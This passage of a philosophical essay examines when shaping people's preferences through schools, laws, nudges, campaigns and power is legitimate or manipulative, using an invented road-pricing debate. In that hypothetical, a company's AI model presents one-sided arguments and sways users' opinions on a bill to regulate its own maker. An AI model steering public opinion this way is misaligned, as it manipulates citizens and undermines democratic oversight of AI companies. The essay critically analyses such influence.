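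The philosopher Sonia Maria Pavel doubts that any of these definitions can separate indoctrination from education. In *The Limits of “Indoctrination” Talk* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she considers what a primary school teacher might put on her classroom wall. A national flag favours nationalism, and adding other countries' flags starts new arguments. A teacher in Idaho put up "Everyone is welcome here", with drawings of hands in different skin tones, and was reprimanded. Bare walls shape children too. We also can't ask whether seven-year-olds love their country open-mindedly, because schooling is supposed to develop their ability to be open-minded. Pavel concludes that people should stop asking whether a lesson is indoctrination and argue instead about what schools ought to teach.

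Bare school walls are not neutral, and neither is a random feed. Pavel's argument is strong against anyone who wants to test individual posters, but weaker against the claim that a school that punishes pupils for asking questions is worse than one that answers their questions. A line can be vague and still have clear cases on each side. But she is right that we can't decide what counts as due regard for evidence, or which closed-minded beliefs are worrying, without some view of what children should learn.

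### Three standards for bringing up children

Other philosophers start from what adults owe to children. The best-known proposal is Joel Feinberg's "right to an open future", from 1980. Feinberg thought children hold some adult rights in trust. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would already be violating her right to walk there later. Parents who deny a child an education may likewise be violating her future right to choose her own way of life. Feinberg wrote that education should give children "as many open opportunities as possible", and that an ideal neutral state would expose them to "the largest and most random possible assortment of influences".

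Millum (2014), in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, shows how much this right would demand if taken literally. In one example, a sect admits only people baptised as infants, and its leader offers to baptise Graeme's baby daughter for free. By refusing, Graeme closes an option she might have wanted, but it seems absurd to say that he violates her rights. A more moderate version would require only a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that plausible, but it needs some other principle to determine which options matter.

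Millum also argues that Feinberg's right doesn't cover the shaping of preferences. The right protects in advance the freedoms a child will have as an adult. Adults have no general right against others influencing what they want, so influencing a child's wants can't violate such a right in advance. He still thinks brainwashing a child is wrong, because it damages her ability to think for herself.

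Feinberg's defenders might answer that a child's future isn't open if her upbringing ensures she will only ever want one kind of life. But Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, points out that even the Amish, a Christian community that lives mostly apart from modern society, want their children to follow Amish values of their own accord. So living by values one endorses isn't enough for an open future, and his defenders still have to explain what real access to other ways of life would involve.

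Amy Gutmann's *Democratic Education* (1987) argues that citizens should decide together how education will shape future citizens. Every society passes on its values through its schools, whether or not anyone plans it, and she wants citizens to do this deliberately, which she calls "conscious social reproduction". She sets two limits. Non-repression bars the state and any group within it from using education to restrict rational deliberation about different ideas of the good life and the good society. Non-discrimination requires that every educable child receive an adequate education. Within these limits, citizens may make choices that she would consider unwise.

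The main objection is that the limits favour people who value deliberation. Parents who believe that comparing religions endangers a child's soul will not accept a school system designed to make their children do so. Gutmann can reply that the alternative is to let one generation decide what the next may think about. That is a good reason for the limits, but it defends a particular ideal, which the parents reject.

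In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), Matthew Clayton applies to parents a standard that many liberals apply to governments. Like a state, parents have great power over people who never chose to be under it. He argues that they should use this power only on grounds their children could later accept as reasonable adults, whatever religion or idea of the good life those adults hold. Parents may therefore teach a child to be fair, but they shouldn't enrol her in a church. The standard doesn't depend on whether the child actually approves later, so a religious upbringing isn't justified by the child growing up to be a grateful believer.

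Critics reply that this standard places too heavy a burden on families. A shared faith can help make a family close, and a child raised in a religion may come to understand it in a way that a later convert can't. The standard also depends on which adults count as reasonable. A grown daughter who thinks her parents had a duty to baptise her might wonder why her view counts for less than that of a daughter who resents her baptism.

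Suppose the schools of the invented country taught fourteen-year-olds that road pricing is right. Feinberg's standard would give little guidance, since every pupil could still oppose the policy as an adult. Gutmann would ask whether citizens had a say in the lesson and whether pupils could hear and make the case against it. Clayton's standard would permit appeals to clean air and fair access to roads, but not to the idea that a simple life without cars is best.

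### Laws that form the preferences they serve

Many economists and lawyers think governments should take adults' preferences as given. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued since the 1980s that this policy isn't neutral, because people's preferences partly reflect existing laws.

Laws shape preferences partly because they decide who starts with what, and people value things more once they own them. In a 1990 experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, people who had just received a mug wanted about $7 to part with it, while people without one would pay only about $3. If the law has always let drivers use roads for free, they will see road pricing as taking something from them. If it had instead given residents a right to quiet streets, drivers would be used to paying for permission. A minister who abandons road pricing because drivers dislike it is partly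 deferring to a preference that earlier laws helped create.

Sunstein concludes that a democracy may sometimes override or reshape the preferences people show in their private choices. *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?* (Ferejohn, 1993) describes Sunstein's three kinds of case. In the first, people's considered judgments as citizens conflict with what they choose as consumers, as when a man who watches mostly quiz shows votes for a public broadcaster that makes documentaries. In the second, people have adapted to unjust conditions or too few options, like the Indian widows discussed earlier. In the third, choices that seem reasonable one at a time harm a person over her lifetime, as with addiction.

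The quiz-show case is the least paternalistic, since the state would be choosing between two things the same man wants. But the state would be giving his vote priority over his viewing, although both have social causes.

Ferejohn considers two views that are suspicious of such intervention. One holds that people have complete preferences before society or the state does anything. On that view, trying to change their preferences seems useless and lacks authority, because authority comes only from individuals' agreement. Ferejohn argues that even this view need not generally rule out intervention, depending on the meaning of "preferences". For instance, if a smoker's basic preference is for a long and pleasant life, a campaign that puts him off cigarettes may help him satisfy it.

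The other view, which he calls Burkean after the conservative thinker Edmund Burke, accepts that institutions form preferences but doubts that anyone can predict the results or that politicians would choose well. Ferejohn replies that these doubts are no reason to trust markets or customs more than governments. Deciding whether the state should intervene requires a theory that predicts what will happen if it does and if it doesn't.

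This reply removes the presumption in favour of leaving preferences alone, but it does little to justify any particular intervention, because the predictions are often poor. Even the Chinese textbook reform, which a powerful government planned in detail, missed some of its aims. Unlike most other influences, a government can also punish people who disagree with its choice.

Porat (2021), in *Changing People's Preferences by the State and the Law*, lists three objections to states deliberately changing preferences: doing so infringes people's freedom, it treats them like children, and officials may abuse the power for themselves or for lobbyists. A fast-food company might, for example, persuade a government to promote a taste for its products. Officials might also move from mild methods to harsh ones, or from changing preferences about diet to changing preferences about sexuality. Porat thinks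 these objections are weaker as general rules, because laws shape preferences whatever lawmakers intend. If the state changed preferences openly, the public and the courts could scrutinise what it did. He acknowledges the reply that the unavoidable side effects of laws don't justify deliberate attempts to change preferences, and he defends such attempts only in some kinds of cases.

His argument for openness also has a practical problem, which he admits. Bans are easy to see, while gentler methods may depend on people not quite noticing them. The methods that seem to leave people most free can therefore be the hardest to scrutinise.

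### Nudges and preference architecture

Nudges are the usual example of a gentle method. Sunstein and Thaler argue that governments should help people get what they themselves want, and that some influence on people's choices is inevitable. A canteen has to put the food in some order, and any order affects what customers choose, so the manager may as well pick the one that helps them. Sunstein and Thaler call this libertarian paternalism because it leaves every option available and is meant to respect people's own goals.

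Kniess (2021), in *Libertarian Paternalism and the Problem of Preference Architecture*, argues that the reasoning behind libertarian paternalism leads further than its supporters want to go. If a law required every canteen to put salad first, some people would grow up without knowing any other arrangement and might come to prefer salad. The way society arranges choices influences what people want as well as how well they get it. Kniess calls this preference architecture, and it is as unavoidable as putting the food in a canteen in some order.

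Defenders of nudges then face a dilemma. If inevitability justifies influencing people's choices for their own good, it seems to justify influencing their goals for their own good too. But then "their own good" can't simply mean what they want, since the government is deciding what they will want. If inevitability doesn't justify influencing people's goals, it doesn't justify influencing their choices, and libertarian paternalism loses one of its best arguments. Sunstein has seen part of the problem, writing that "choice architects might be engineering the very judgment from which they are claiming authority".

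Kniess's solution borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people agreeing on principles of justice without knowing what kind of life they would want. They would still want things that are useful for almost any life, such as health and income, which Rawls called primary goods. Kniess proposes that governments may shape easily changed preferences in ways that give people more primary goods, for example by encouraging saving for old age. Governments may help people act on firm preferences only if those preferences don't undermine fair social arrangements and satisfying them doesn't shape future preferences in ways that leave people with fewer primary goods. So a government shouldn't nudge a nation of unhealthy eaters towards more unhealthy food, even if that is what they want.

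Primary goods can conflict. Road pricing, for example, may improve health and shorten journeys while leaving some drivers poorer. The list of goods doesn't determine how to weigh them, so Kniess argues that citizens have to decide democratically. He admits that this looks circular, because preference architecture shapes the preferences of the citizens who vote on it. He answers that free public discussion can itself change people's preferences, so votes don't merely reflect the preferences the system produced.

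That answer depends on how free and varied the discussion is. Someone will probably question whatever the government has been encouraging if people have access to rival newspapers, unions and churches, but perhaps nobody will if they all rely on one assistant, as Marta's friends might.

### Conditions for shaping people in public

None of these writers thinks a state can avoid influencing its citizens' preferences. Their remedies suggest four conditions under which it may influence them deliberately. The influence should be open, so that people can find out what the state is doing and why. It should be contestable, so that they can raise objections with someone who has to answer them. It should be revisable, so that later citizens can undo it. The people in charge should be accountable to those they influence, for instance by facing elections.

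A private company's assistant that reaches as many people as a school system raises similar worries, but the company is not elected. The table compares the company in the invented country with a school system under an elected government.

| Condition | School system | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Anyone can read the curriculum and textbooks | The company may publish its rules, but nobody sees all the conversations |
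| Contestability | Parents can complain to schools, ministers and courts | Users can complain, but the company need not answer |
| Revisability | Voters can change the curriculum, slowly | The company can change the assistant overnight, and voters can do so only by passing a law |
| Accountability | Ministers can lose office | Managers answer mainly to the company's owners |

The school column is generous to schools, since many parents have never read a curriculum and curricula decide few elections. The company also has a good reply: children must go to school, while adults can stop using an assistant. This weakens the case for holding the company to the same standard as schools, and a small company with many rivals may owe the public little more than honesty. But an adult who stops using the assistant still has to live under the laws her neighbours vote for, and they may go on using it.

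By these conditions, the company would need more oversight if it wanted to shape opinion deliberately. Parliament could require it to announce changes in how the assistant handles political questions, let independent researchers test the assistant, and answer complaints before a regulator. None of this would require the state to decide what the assistant says about road pricing. Letting ministers decide that would give voters some control over the assistant, but it would also give ministers a new way to influence voters, which is the abuse that worries Porat.

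The conditions may also be too weak. Suppose 52% of voters approve a law requiring schools to teach that opponents of road pricing are selfish and not worth listening to. The government publishes the lessons, courts hear complaints, and a later parliament can repeal the law. The scheme seems to meet all four conditions, but it is propaganda.

Revisability weakens over time in such a case. Each year, 200,000 young people reach voting age and replace 200,000 voters who die. Suppose 80% of the new voters approve of the law, and nobody else changes their mind. After ten years, 2 million of the 10 million voters will have had the new lessons. If the voters who died were typical of the rest, approval will have risen from 52% to 57.6%. At the start, opponents needed to win over just over 200,000 people to repeal the law. Ten years later they need to win over more than 760,000, many of whom have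 learned at school not to listen to the law's opponents.

Gutmann's non-repression limit would forbid the lessons, however large the majority, because they restrict deliberation. A country could also make such laws expire unless parliament renews them, but renewal would depend on voters who had taken the lessons. Non-repression works better because it applies before the lessons have changed anyone. But it assumes that people ought to be able to hear and weigh opposing views, so it isn't purely procedural, and a majority that sincerely rejected this assumption would see the limit as imposing someone else's values on their children. The case for the limit has to be that without it, today's majority could prevent the next generation from disagreeing.

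## Campaigns and representatives who help create public opinion

Elections are meant to make lawmakers answer to the people who live under their laws. On the common picture, citizens want certain things, elect representatives who promise them, and vote those representatives out if they don't deliver. Many political scientists therefore test a democracy by comparing government policy with what people tell pollsters, and treat a close match as a good sign.

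A match between policy and public opinion is less reassuring if representatives helped to create the opinion. Suppose the transport minister of the invented country praises road pricing for a year, then points to the polls and says he is only giving people what they want. The support of voters who took his advice is not independent evidence that the advice was good.

### Voters who follow their leaders

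In 2017 David Broockman and Daniel Butler published field experiments in which sitting US state legislators sent constituents official letters with randomly assigned content. Some letters stated the legislator's position on an issue, with or without much argument. In a seemingly unrelated telephone survey, voters often adopted the legislator's position, even when the letter gave little reason for it. They also didn't think worse of legislators who took positions they opposed. The letters may have worked better than campaign leaflets usually do because they came from people's own representatives and concerned issues rather than candidates.

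Rune Slothuus and Martin Bisgaard found something similar in Denmark, where a party suddenly reversed its position on two major welfare issues. They surveyed the same citizens five times around the reversals and reported in 2021 that the party's supporters changed their opinions immediately and substantially, even when the new position went against their earlier views.

John Zaller gave the best-known explanation of how leaders shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his account, people receive messages from politicians, journalists and experts, accept those that fit their general leanings, and answer pollsters based on whatever comes to mind at that moment. If the leaders on their side change the message, their answers change too.

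Political leaders don't always succeed in shaping public opinion. *Limits of Elite Influence on Public Opinion* finds that US opinion in the months before the Iraq war did not follow the pattern Zaller's model predicts, and concludes that people can sometimes evaluate information without cues from party leaders. Zaller later wrote in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that his book had understated the force of opinions that elites cannot easily shape, some of which citizens may be unable to put into words for a pollster.

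Following a leader isn't necessarily foolish either. A nurse with no time to study transport policy may reasonably adopt the position of a party whose values she shares, just as she expects patients to trust her about medicine. So the evidence casts doubt on the common picture, but it doesn't show that anyone manipulated these voters.

### Competing frames

Perhaps it doesn't matter that politicians shape opinion, as long as their rivals try to shape it differently. Political psychologists study this with frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that emphasize one consideration. A single frame can have a large effect. In a survey experiment by Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault, 85% of people would allow a hate group to hold a rally when the question began with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

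Dennis Chong and James Druckman published experiments in 2007 on what happens when frames compete. They used two issues, a proposal to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally, and recruited students and other adults. They first had separate groups rate how persuasive various arguments were, then used the ratings to sort frames into strong and weak. On urban growth, for example, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour and economic cost a strong argument against. They then randomly assigned other participants to see a frame on one side, the same frame more than once, opposing frames of equal or unequal strength, or no frame at all.

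Chong and Druckman found that the quality of a frame mattered more than how often people saw it. Strong frames moved opinion, while weak ones did little even when repeated. Two strong opposing frames tended to cancel each other, but competition did not remove the influence of framing, because a strong frame usually beat a weak one. They also warned that a strong frame is one that people find convincing, and that it may rest on exaggerations or lies.

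In 2010 they reported that timing matters too. Opposing messages neutralised each other when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought the messages through as they arrived gave more weight to the first one.

Suppose an argument about shorter queues raises support for road pricing by 6 points, an argument about low-paid drivers lowers it by 6, and half of any effect fades within a week. If voters hear both on the day of a referendum, support doesn't change. If they hear about queues a week earlier and about low-paid drivers on the day, support falls by 3 points. In the reverse order, it rises by 3. The order makes a difference of 6 points, even though both sides have the same space and equally strong arguments.

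Party conflict can also weaken the effect of good arguments. Druckman, Erik Peterson and Slothuus found in 2013 that when participants believed the parties were far apart on an issue, they relied more on which party backed a proposal and less on the strength of the arguments, and felt more confident in the opinions they formed. A 2022 meta-analysis by Eran Amsalem and Alon Zoizner found that framing had medium-sized effects on political attitudes and little effect on behaviour, and that its effects were weaker when people met competing frames.

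These experiments suggest a baseline of fair competition, meaning the opinions people would hold if they heard each side's best arguments at about the same time. A critic can use this baseline without knowing which side is right, but she has to decide which sides to include, which of their arguments are best, and when people should hear them.

### Lindblom's circle

Competition helps only on questions that leaders disagree about, a point the political scientist Charles Lindblom emphasized in *Politics and Markets* (1977). He and Robert Dahl used the word "polyarchy" for the systems usually called liberal democracies. According to a review of the book in The New York Review of Books, Lindblom contrasted these systems with communist regimes, whose rulers claimed to know the correct theory of society and could therefore ignore what their subjects wanted. Leaders in a polyarchy are supposed to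 be guided by the people's "volitions," Lindblom's word for what people decide they want after some thought.

Lindblom worried that leaders may teach people to want what those leaders are already prepared to give them, a problem he called circularity. The public can then control very little even when elections are free, votes are counted honestly and governments are responsive. According to *Neo-Pluralism*, Dahl had claimed in 1967 that one advantage of having several centres of power is that it promotes the consent of all citizens in the long run. If Lindblom was right, leaders may have produced some of that consent.

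Lindblom thought circularity was mild on secondary issues, where parties openly argue, and much worse on what he called grand issues, such as private enterprise and the distribution of wealth. (The next section covers the special part he gave business in this.) He was suspicious when nearly everyone agreed about complicated institutions, because people who thought freely would probably disagree more. But people may also agree because an institution works well, so near-unanimity is a reason to look for circularity but doesn't prove it.

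In the invented country, road pricing is a secondary issue because people argue about it all the time. Whether cars should have first claim on the streets may be a grand issue. If the minister, his opponents and the assistant all assume that cars should, a lively debate about charges could leave that assumption unchallenged.

Circularity is a matter of degree. If the minister's own speeches account for 3 of the 46 points of support, he can't claim those 3 points as a mandate, though he might claim the other 43. But earlier ministers helped to form that support too, and some of them may have belonged to his party. Lindblom explains why a match between opinion and policy proves little. His argument doesn't establish what people would want if officials didn't influence opinion, and a critic needs some idea of what they would want to claim manipulation.

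### Opinion with the best available information

In 1992, Zaller defined elite domination as a situation in which elites lead citizens to hold opinions they would not hold if they knew the best available information and analysis. On this definition, doctors who persuaded smokers that cigarettes cause cancer did not dominate them, even if the smokers knew little about epidemiology. A politician who uses a forged study to win support for a policy does dominate his supporters if they would reject the policy once they knew the truth.

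Zaller used a parable about a country called Purple Land to describe how people could follow elites without being dominated by them. Citizens there take their lead from experts who share their values, and experts on each side study new problems as they arise. As a result, citizens hold roughly the opinions they would reach if they could study the problems themselves. Zaller thought the United States came surprisingly close to the system of public information this requires, though he later acknowledged major problems with the parable.

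In 1996 Larry Bartels used surveys to estimate how a fully informed American electorate would have voted. He compared well-informed and badly informed people of similar age, income, education and so on, and calculated the result if everyone had voted like the well-informed people who resembled them. Over six presidential elections, he estimated that incumbents did almost 5 percentage points better than they would have with that electorate, and Democrats almost 2 points better. The method assumes that information explains the remaining differences between the two groups. In Zaller's theory, the people who know most about politics also receive the most messages from elites, so the informed voters may have absorbed more of the influence the critic is worried about.

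Zaller's definition also requires someone to decide which information and analysis is best. If experts decide, their mistakes become the standard. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder. An American who accepted this from psychiatrists in 1960 held the opinion that the leading professional analysis supported, so by Zaller's definition nobody dominated him. Gay people who rejected the classification were right, but the profession did not yet count what they knew about their own lives as the best analysis.

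If organisers of a deliberative experiment decide instead, they have to choose the briefing papers and witnesses. A panel with members from every side could approve the papers, but somebody must choose the panel. On many subjects, the best available analysis also leaves out whatever nobody has had the money to study.

Jennifer Hochschild takes a more openly moral approach in *Should the Mass Public Follow Elite Opinion?* (2013). She argues that as long as the public sometimes refuses to follow elites, we can judge cases of following by independent criteria, such as whether the public's rebellions serve liberal-democratic or utilitarian purposes. This is a sensible way to evaluate the results, but a critic who uses it has to defend her purposes as well as her facts, and people who reject those purposes will not accept her conclusion.

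### Educating voters or manipulating them

Jane Mansbridge's *Rethinking Representation* (2003) starts from how politicians behave between elections. On the usual account, a representative makes promises and voters later check whether she kept them. Mansbridge described several other kinds of representation, including anticipatory representation, in which the representative tries to please the voters she will face at the next election. Because those voters' preferences aren't settled yet, she can prepare by changing her policies or what the voters want.

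Mansbridge distinguished two ways representatives can change voters' preferences. They educate voters by arguing on the merits and in line with the voters' interests, and manipulate voters by deceiving them or leading them away from those interests. She thought people's interests were closer to what they would want after good discussion and some experience of the results than to what they want today.

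The minister would be educating drivers if he won their support for the scheme by telling them truthfully that charges would shorten their journeys, and manipulating them if he invented the figures. The difficult cases involve truthful arguments that persuade people to accept a loss. Suppose a cleaner who drives to work would lose £500 a year, but the minister convinces her that clean air for the city's children is worth it. If her interests are only financial, he has led her away from them, but if they include living in a city she thinks is decent, he may have helped her. Whether he educated or manipulated her depends on what her interests are, and he and her trade union may well disagree about that.

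Mansbridge argued that the standards for anticipatory representation are systemic. They apply to the whole network of politicians, parties, media and voters, not just to one representative and her constituents, and they concern the quality of deliberation. So we would ask whether the cleaner heard from her union as well as from the minister, and whether journalists checked the minister's figures. On this view, no single politician has to be perfectly balanced, and it is less urgent to know what the minister was thinking.

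### Constituencies that representation forms

Lisa Disch, a political theorist at the University of Michigan, thinks it is a mistake to look for preferences formed apart from politics. In *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, Disch (2011) describes a "dilemma of democratic competence", in which researchers expect representatives to respond to what people want, find that what people want depends on the context, and conclude that something is wrong with the voters. Disch thinks the problem is the researchers' expectation. In her view, representation is partly a way of mobilising people, and it helps to form the groups and interests that representatives claim to speak for.

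Lisa Disch gives everyday examples of how campaigns and representatives help create public opinion in a 2021 podcast interview, Democracy Paradox's *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*. Few Americans in the 1970s were thinking about the lead in their petrol, but campaigners and politicians persuaded them to pay more for unleaded. A slogan such as "Medicare for All" gives only rough guidance on policy, but it shows people what an election is about and who is on which side. Movements that reject leaders also shape opinion. The Occupy Wall Street slogan "We are the 99%" gave people a picture of society in which they could see themselves. In the civil rights movement, the student organisation SNCC set up freedom schools that sharecroppers had not necessarily demanded but flocked to.

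The same process could happen with road pricing. A woman in the invented country drives to a night shift, rents a flat beside a main road and has a son with asthma. Her circumstances don't determine whether she sees herself mainly as a motorist or as a parent who wants clean air. She may come to see herself as one or the other because a drivers' club or a health charity finds her, explains her situation in its own terms and asks for her support. Whichever group reaches her first shapes her view, but it would be odd to call the charity manipulative just because she had never thought about exhaust fumes before.

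Disch calls the resulting difficulty the constituency paradox. We want to control our representatives, since democracy is meaningless otherwise. But we also want them to be creative, because a government that only reflected our present wishes would change nothing. Representatives therefore have to defer to constituencies they are also trying to transform.

Disch has a practical argument for accepting influence from above. Organising is hard, and those most likely to do it without prompting are wealthy people who think their property is under threat. If we trusted only demands that arose spontaneously, we would mostly hear from them. She is therefore willing to tolerate more of what might look like manipulation to someone who expects constituencies to form on their own.

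She judges the legitimacy of the representative system as a whole by its "reflexivity", the extent to which it brings out objections from the people it represents, including objections they have not yet put into words, and takes account of them. We should ask whether the night-shift driver can reject the story the charity tells about her, find someone who tells a different one, and make either of them change course. This matters much more than how closely policy matches the driver's earlier opinions.

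### Does anything still count as manipulation?

A 2022 review of Disch's *Making Constituencies* (2021) raises two objections. The first is that the book sometimes suggests that representatives create constituencies entirely and sometimes that they activate identities people already have. If representatives created everything, it would be hard to explain why some attempts to mobilise people fail. The second is that if people have no preferences outside politics, critics can't accuse politicians of betraying those preferences, and so seem to have no grounds for calling one way of mobilising people morally better than another. Disch plainly thinks some ways are worse. She argues, for instance, that leaders have harmed US democracy by "sorting" citizens into hostile camps, playing up some conflicts and suppressing others.

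Disch's reply to the moral objection is in effect that she has replaced the standard for judging leaders with a different one. Reflexivity gives her a reason to criticise leaders who make it harder to vote or organise, whatever voters want. The reviewer similarly suggests judging sorting by whether the process behind it is inclusive and deliberative.

Disch also says in the interview that there is a line between representation and manipulation. Her example is the run-up to the Iraq war. Drawing on an article by the journalist Mark Danner, she says that US and British leaders had already agreed to go to war but staged a search for weapons so that the decision would look like the result of an investigation. She thinks this was worse than simply lying, because they pretended to be doing something they were not doing.

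The example is persuasive, but reflexivity alone doesn't seem to explain why the pretence was wrong. Millions of people objected to the war before it began, many of them in the streets, so the system did bring out objections. It may have taken too little account of them, but the pretence would have been wrong even if parliament had given every protester a hearing. The natural explanation is that the leaders deceived the public about how they were deciding. Disch seems to need a rule against deception as well as a measure of reflexivity. Deception is easier to identify in her example than in a slanted summary of true facts, because the leaders knew what they had agreed.

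Silence is a harder problem for reflexivity. If no night workers complain about road pricing, they may be content, unaware of the details or too tired to go to meetings. Researchers could pay for organisers in randomly chosen towns and see whether night workers there began to object. If they did, the critic would say that the organisers had brought out existing objections, while the minister would say that they had created them. On Disch's account both could be partly right, so the experiment would show that night workers can be mobilised against the scheme, but not what they thought before.

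### Three verdicts on road pricing

The comparison with informed opinion seems to favour the company. Support for the scheme is 43% without the assistant and 46% with it, and it is 50% among people with full information and time to reflect, so the assistant has moved the country towards the informed figure. But Zaller's definition concerns the opinions individual citizens hold, and many people can be misinformed even when the totals are close. Suppose that, if fully informed, 4 million of the 4.6 million supporters would still support the scheme and 1 million of the other 5.4 million adults would come to support it. Informed support would then be 5 million, or 50%, yet 1.6 million people now hold an opinion they would give up. The critic would have to find out how many of them hold it because of the assistant.

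Comparison with competing frames supports the opposite conclusion. Support is 41% among users of the assistant that gives both sides equal space, so a critic could say that one-sided framing added 5 points. The company might reply that its users also read newspapers that attack the scheme, and that voters across the country meet competing frames even if not in one conversation. The critic would need to know whether users hear the objections at about the same time as the assistant's arguments, and whether the newspapers make them well.

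Disch would ask whether people who dislike how the assistant describes them can contest it, which none of the polls measures. Suppose the assistant always presents the dispute as one between motorists and families who want clean air. Night workers with sick children belong to both groups, but the assistant never mentions their own complaint, that the buses stop at midnight. If they can form an association, get the complaint into the assistant's answers and put it to parliament, the 3 points that the assistant added to support may be legitimate. If they can't, the process is defective even if support never changed.

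The standards can disagree completely, as these invented campaigns show:

| Campaign | Informed opinion | Competing frames | Capacity to contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant without rivals gives accurate but one-sided facts, support reaches the informed 50%, and the company ignores complaints | Probably acceptable | Objectionable | Objectionable |
| Two parties tell equally convincing lies, and support stays at 43% in a country with a free press and open elections | Objectionable | Acceptable | Probably acceptable |
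| Two parties argue honestly before well-informed voters, but the law bars new groups from campaigning | Acceptable, as far as anyone has studied the question | Acceptable between the two parties | Objectionable |

These standards also suggest different remedies. Suppose a rumour spreads that the road-pricing cameras cause cancer. A critic who wants informed opinion would have the assistant tell everyone it is false. A critic who relies on competition would make sure a convincing reply reached people soon after the rumour did. Disch's standard would allow the correction but also require that people who distrust the cameras can keep objecting, partly because some may have another complaint, such as surveillance, that nobody has yet put into words for them.

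## Who benefits from the influence and who controls it

Night workers who want the assistant to mention their buses have to persuade whoever controls it. A critic may therefore care less about what people want than about who has the power to change their preferences and who gains from the change. If a car maker and an independent engineer both argue that a new law on brakes is unnecessary, most of us trust the engineer more, even if their arguments are the same. The critic still needs a baseline, which may be a world without one interested party's power or one where influence is distributed more equally.

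### False needs and real interests

In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), the philosopher Herbert Marcuse defined false needs as those that particular social interests impose on people in order to repress them. He included most of the prevailing needs to have fun and to consume as advertisements suggest. Satisfying such a need may make someone happy, but Marcuse still counted it as false because outside powers had shaped it and it helped to perpetuate toil and injustice.

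Marcuse held that only individuals can ultimately say which of their needs are false, and only once they are free to give their own answer. This prevents a committee from deciding for them, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If a man says he really wants his new car, Marcuse can reply that he isn't yet free enough for his answer to count.

Steven Lukes's *Power* (first published in 1974) tried to make claims of collective manipulation testable. Political scientists such as Robert Dahl had studied power by looking at who wins open disputes. Their critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep other people's grievances off the agenda. Lukes added a third dimension, the power to shape what people perceive, believe and want so that they form no grievances. The conflict is then latent, between the interests of the powerful and what the others would want if they were able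 to choose.

Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power Part 5* (2013) reports the usual objection that Lukes defines interests by hypothetical desires. Someone has to say what people would want, and a tyrant could claim to know this better than they do. Lukes called this danger a "paternalist licence for tyranny". He answered that the people subject to power must identify their own interests, by choosing in conditions of relative autonomy and independently of the powerful party, for instance through democratic participation.

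This gives a researcher something to look for, such as a town that the company's assistant doesn't reach. But the town is only another counterfactual baseline, and it takes a further argument to show that what people want there is in their real interest.

Apparent contentment may also be an act. In a later summary of the debate, Lukes (2012) discusses the anthropologist James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and prisoners and argued that they pretend to accept their position to survive, while voicing dissent out of their masters' sight. Where Scott is right, nobody has changed what the victims want, and a critic who says they have been brainwashed has mistaken the act for real contentment.

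Lindblom's account of circularity relies less on hidden interests. He gave business a special part because governments need companies to invest and hire, so ministers attend to what business wants even without a campaign. Companies can also spend far more than most groups to persuade the public, and he thought they helped to keep grand issues such as private enterprise out of serious debate. A critic can investigate who paid for a campaign and who gained from it, but a gain doesn't prove that anyone did wrong. A vaccine maker also profits when people correctly believe that its vaccine works.

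### Acceptance that power produced

*In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), by the philosopher Bernard Williams, proposes a narrower test that doesn't require a list of people's real interests. Under this test, people's acceptance of a justification for coercive power doesn't count if that same power produced the acceptance. For example, a dictator can't justify his rule by citing the support of people he has trained to cheer for him.

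He gives a fuller version in *Truthfulness, Liberalism, Critique*, a chapter of his book *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Suppose one group has more power than another, and a story justifies the difference. The powerful group at least professes the story, and the weaker group generally accepts it. If the stronger group's power is the basic cause of this acceptance, the acceptance doesn't make the arrangement legitimate, and the arrangement is to that extent unjust.

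One objection is that a belief's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. Williams agrees, and he also accepts that a belief can be sound even if someone's power caused it. Children learn arithmetic in schools they are forced to attend, for example, and he describes much successful education as "a benign form of seduction". He therefore turns the principle into a question about whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it.

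For the answer to mean anything, we have to imagine people working it out from roughly where they are. If they keep all their present beliefs, almost every belief will pass, and if they adopt an outsider's beliefs, the test adds nothing to the outsider's opinion. Williams describes four steps that members of the weaker group might go through:

1. They believe that the distribution of power is basically just.
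2. They realise that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group, whom he calls the instructors, taught it to them.
3. They notice that the instructors are in a position to know this only if the system is just, because the instructors' authority comes from the system.
4. They see that the instructors would probably teach the same thing whether or not it was true.

Arithmetic passes the test because teachers have no obvious reason to teach it unless it is probably true, and because lessons show pupils how to check the answers. Neither is true of the story about justice. Williams concludes that once people see this, they have reason to reject the story, not just doubt it, because they already know that the instructors are better off. The step from doubt to rejection relies on his view that power can't justify itself. It leaves open whether somebody could find a better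 argument for the same arrangement.

Williams says the hard part is deciding what counts as "produced by" power. According to Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, Williams answers by asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if they weren't subject to force. This test also needs a counterfactual, but a smaller one than before, because the critic only has to know whether one belief would survive without one party's power, not everything people would want without the influence. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, raises a different difficulty, that the principle is in tension with Williams's wish to derive political standards from politics itself.

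### Opinions about the assistant's own maker

Now suppose the invented country's parliament is debating a bill to put AI companies under a regulator. Of the 10 million adults, 8 million use the assistant. Pollsters find that 45% of users support the bill, compared with 55% of similar people who don't use it, so national support is 47%. The bill would lose a referendum, but it would have won if users had thought like non-users. The company announces that the public trusts it to run without a regulator.

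Williams's steps fit this case well. Some users trust the company because of what its assistant told them. The assistant is a good guide to whether the company deserves that trust only if the company trained it fairly, which is part of what the users need to find out. The company gains from favourable answers whether or not they are true. When the same assistant solves an equation, the company has nothing to gain from a wrong answer, and the user can check the result.

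The company therefore can't count the ten points it gained among users as independent consent. It can still cite much of the remaining opposition to the bill, because 45% of non-users also oppose it, compared with 55% of users. The critic can't treat the 55% support among non-users as the country's true opinion either. Many non-users read newspapers that compete with the assistant for readers, and those newspapers would be glad to see it regulated. She can use Williams's test to decide which evidence of consent to set aside, but not to find a better figure.

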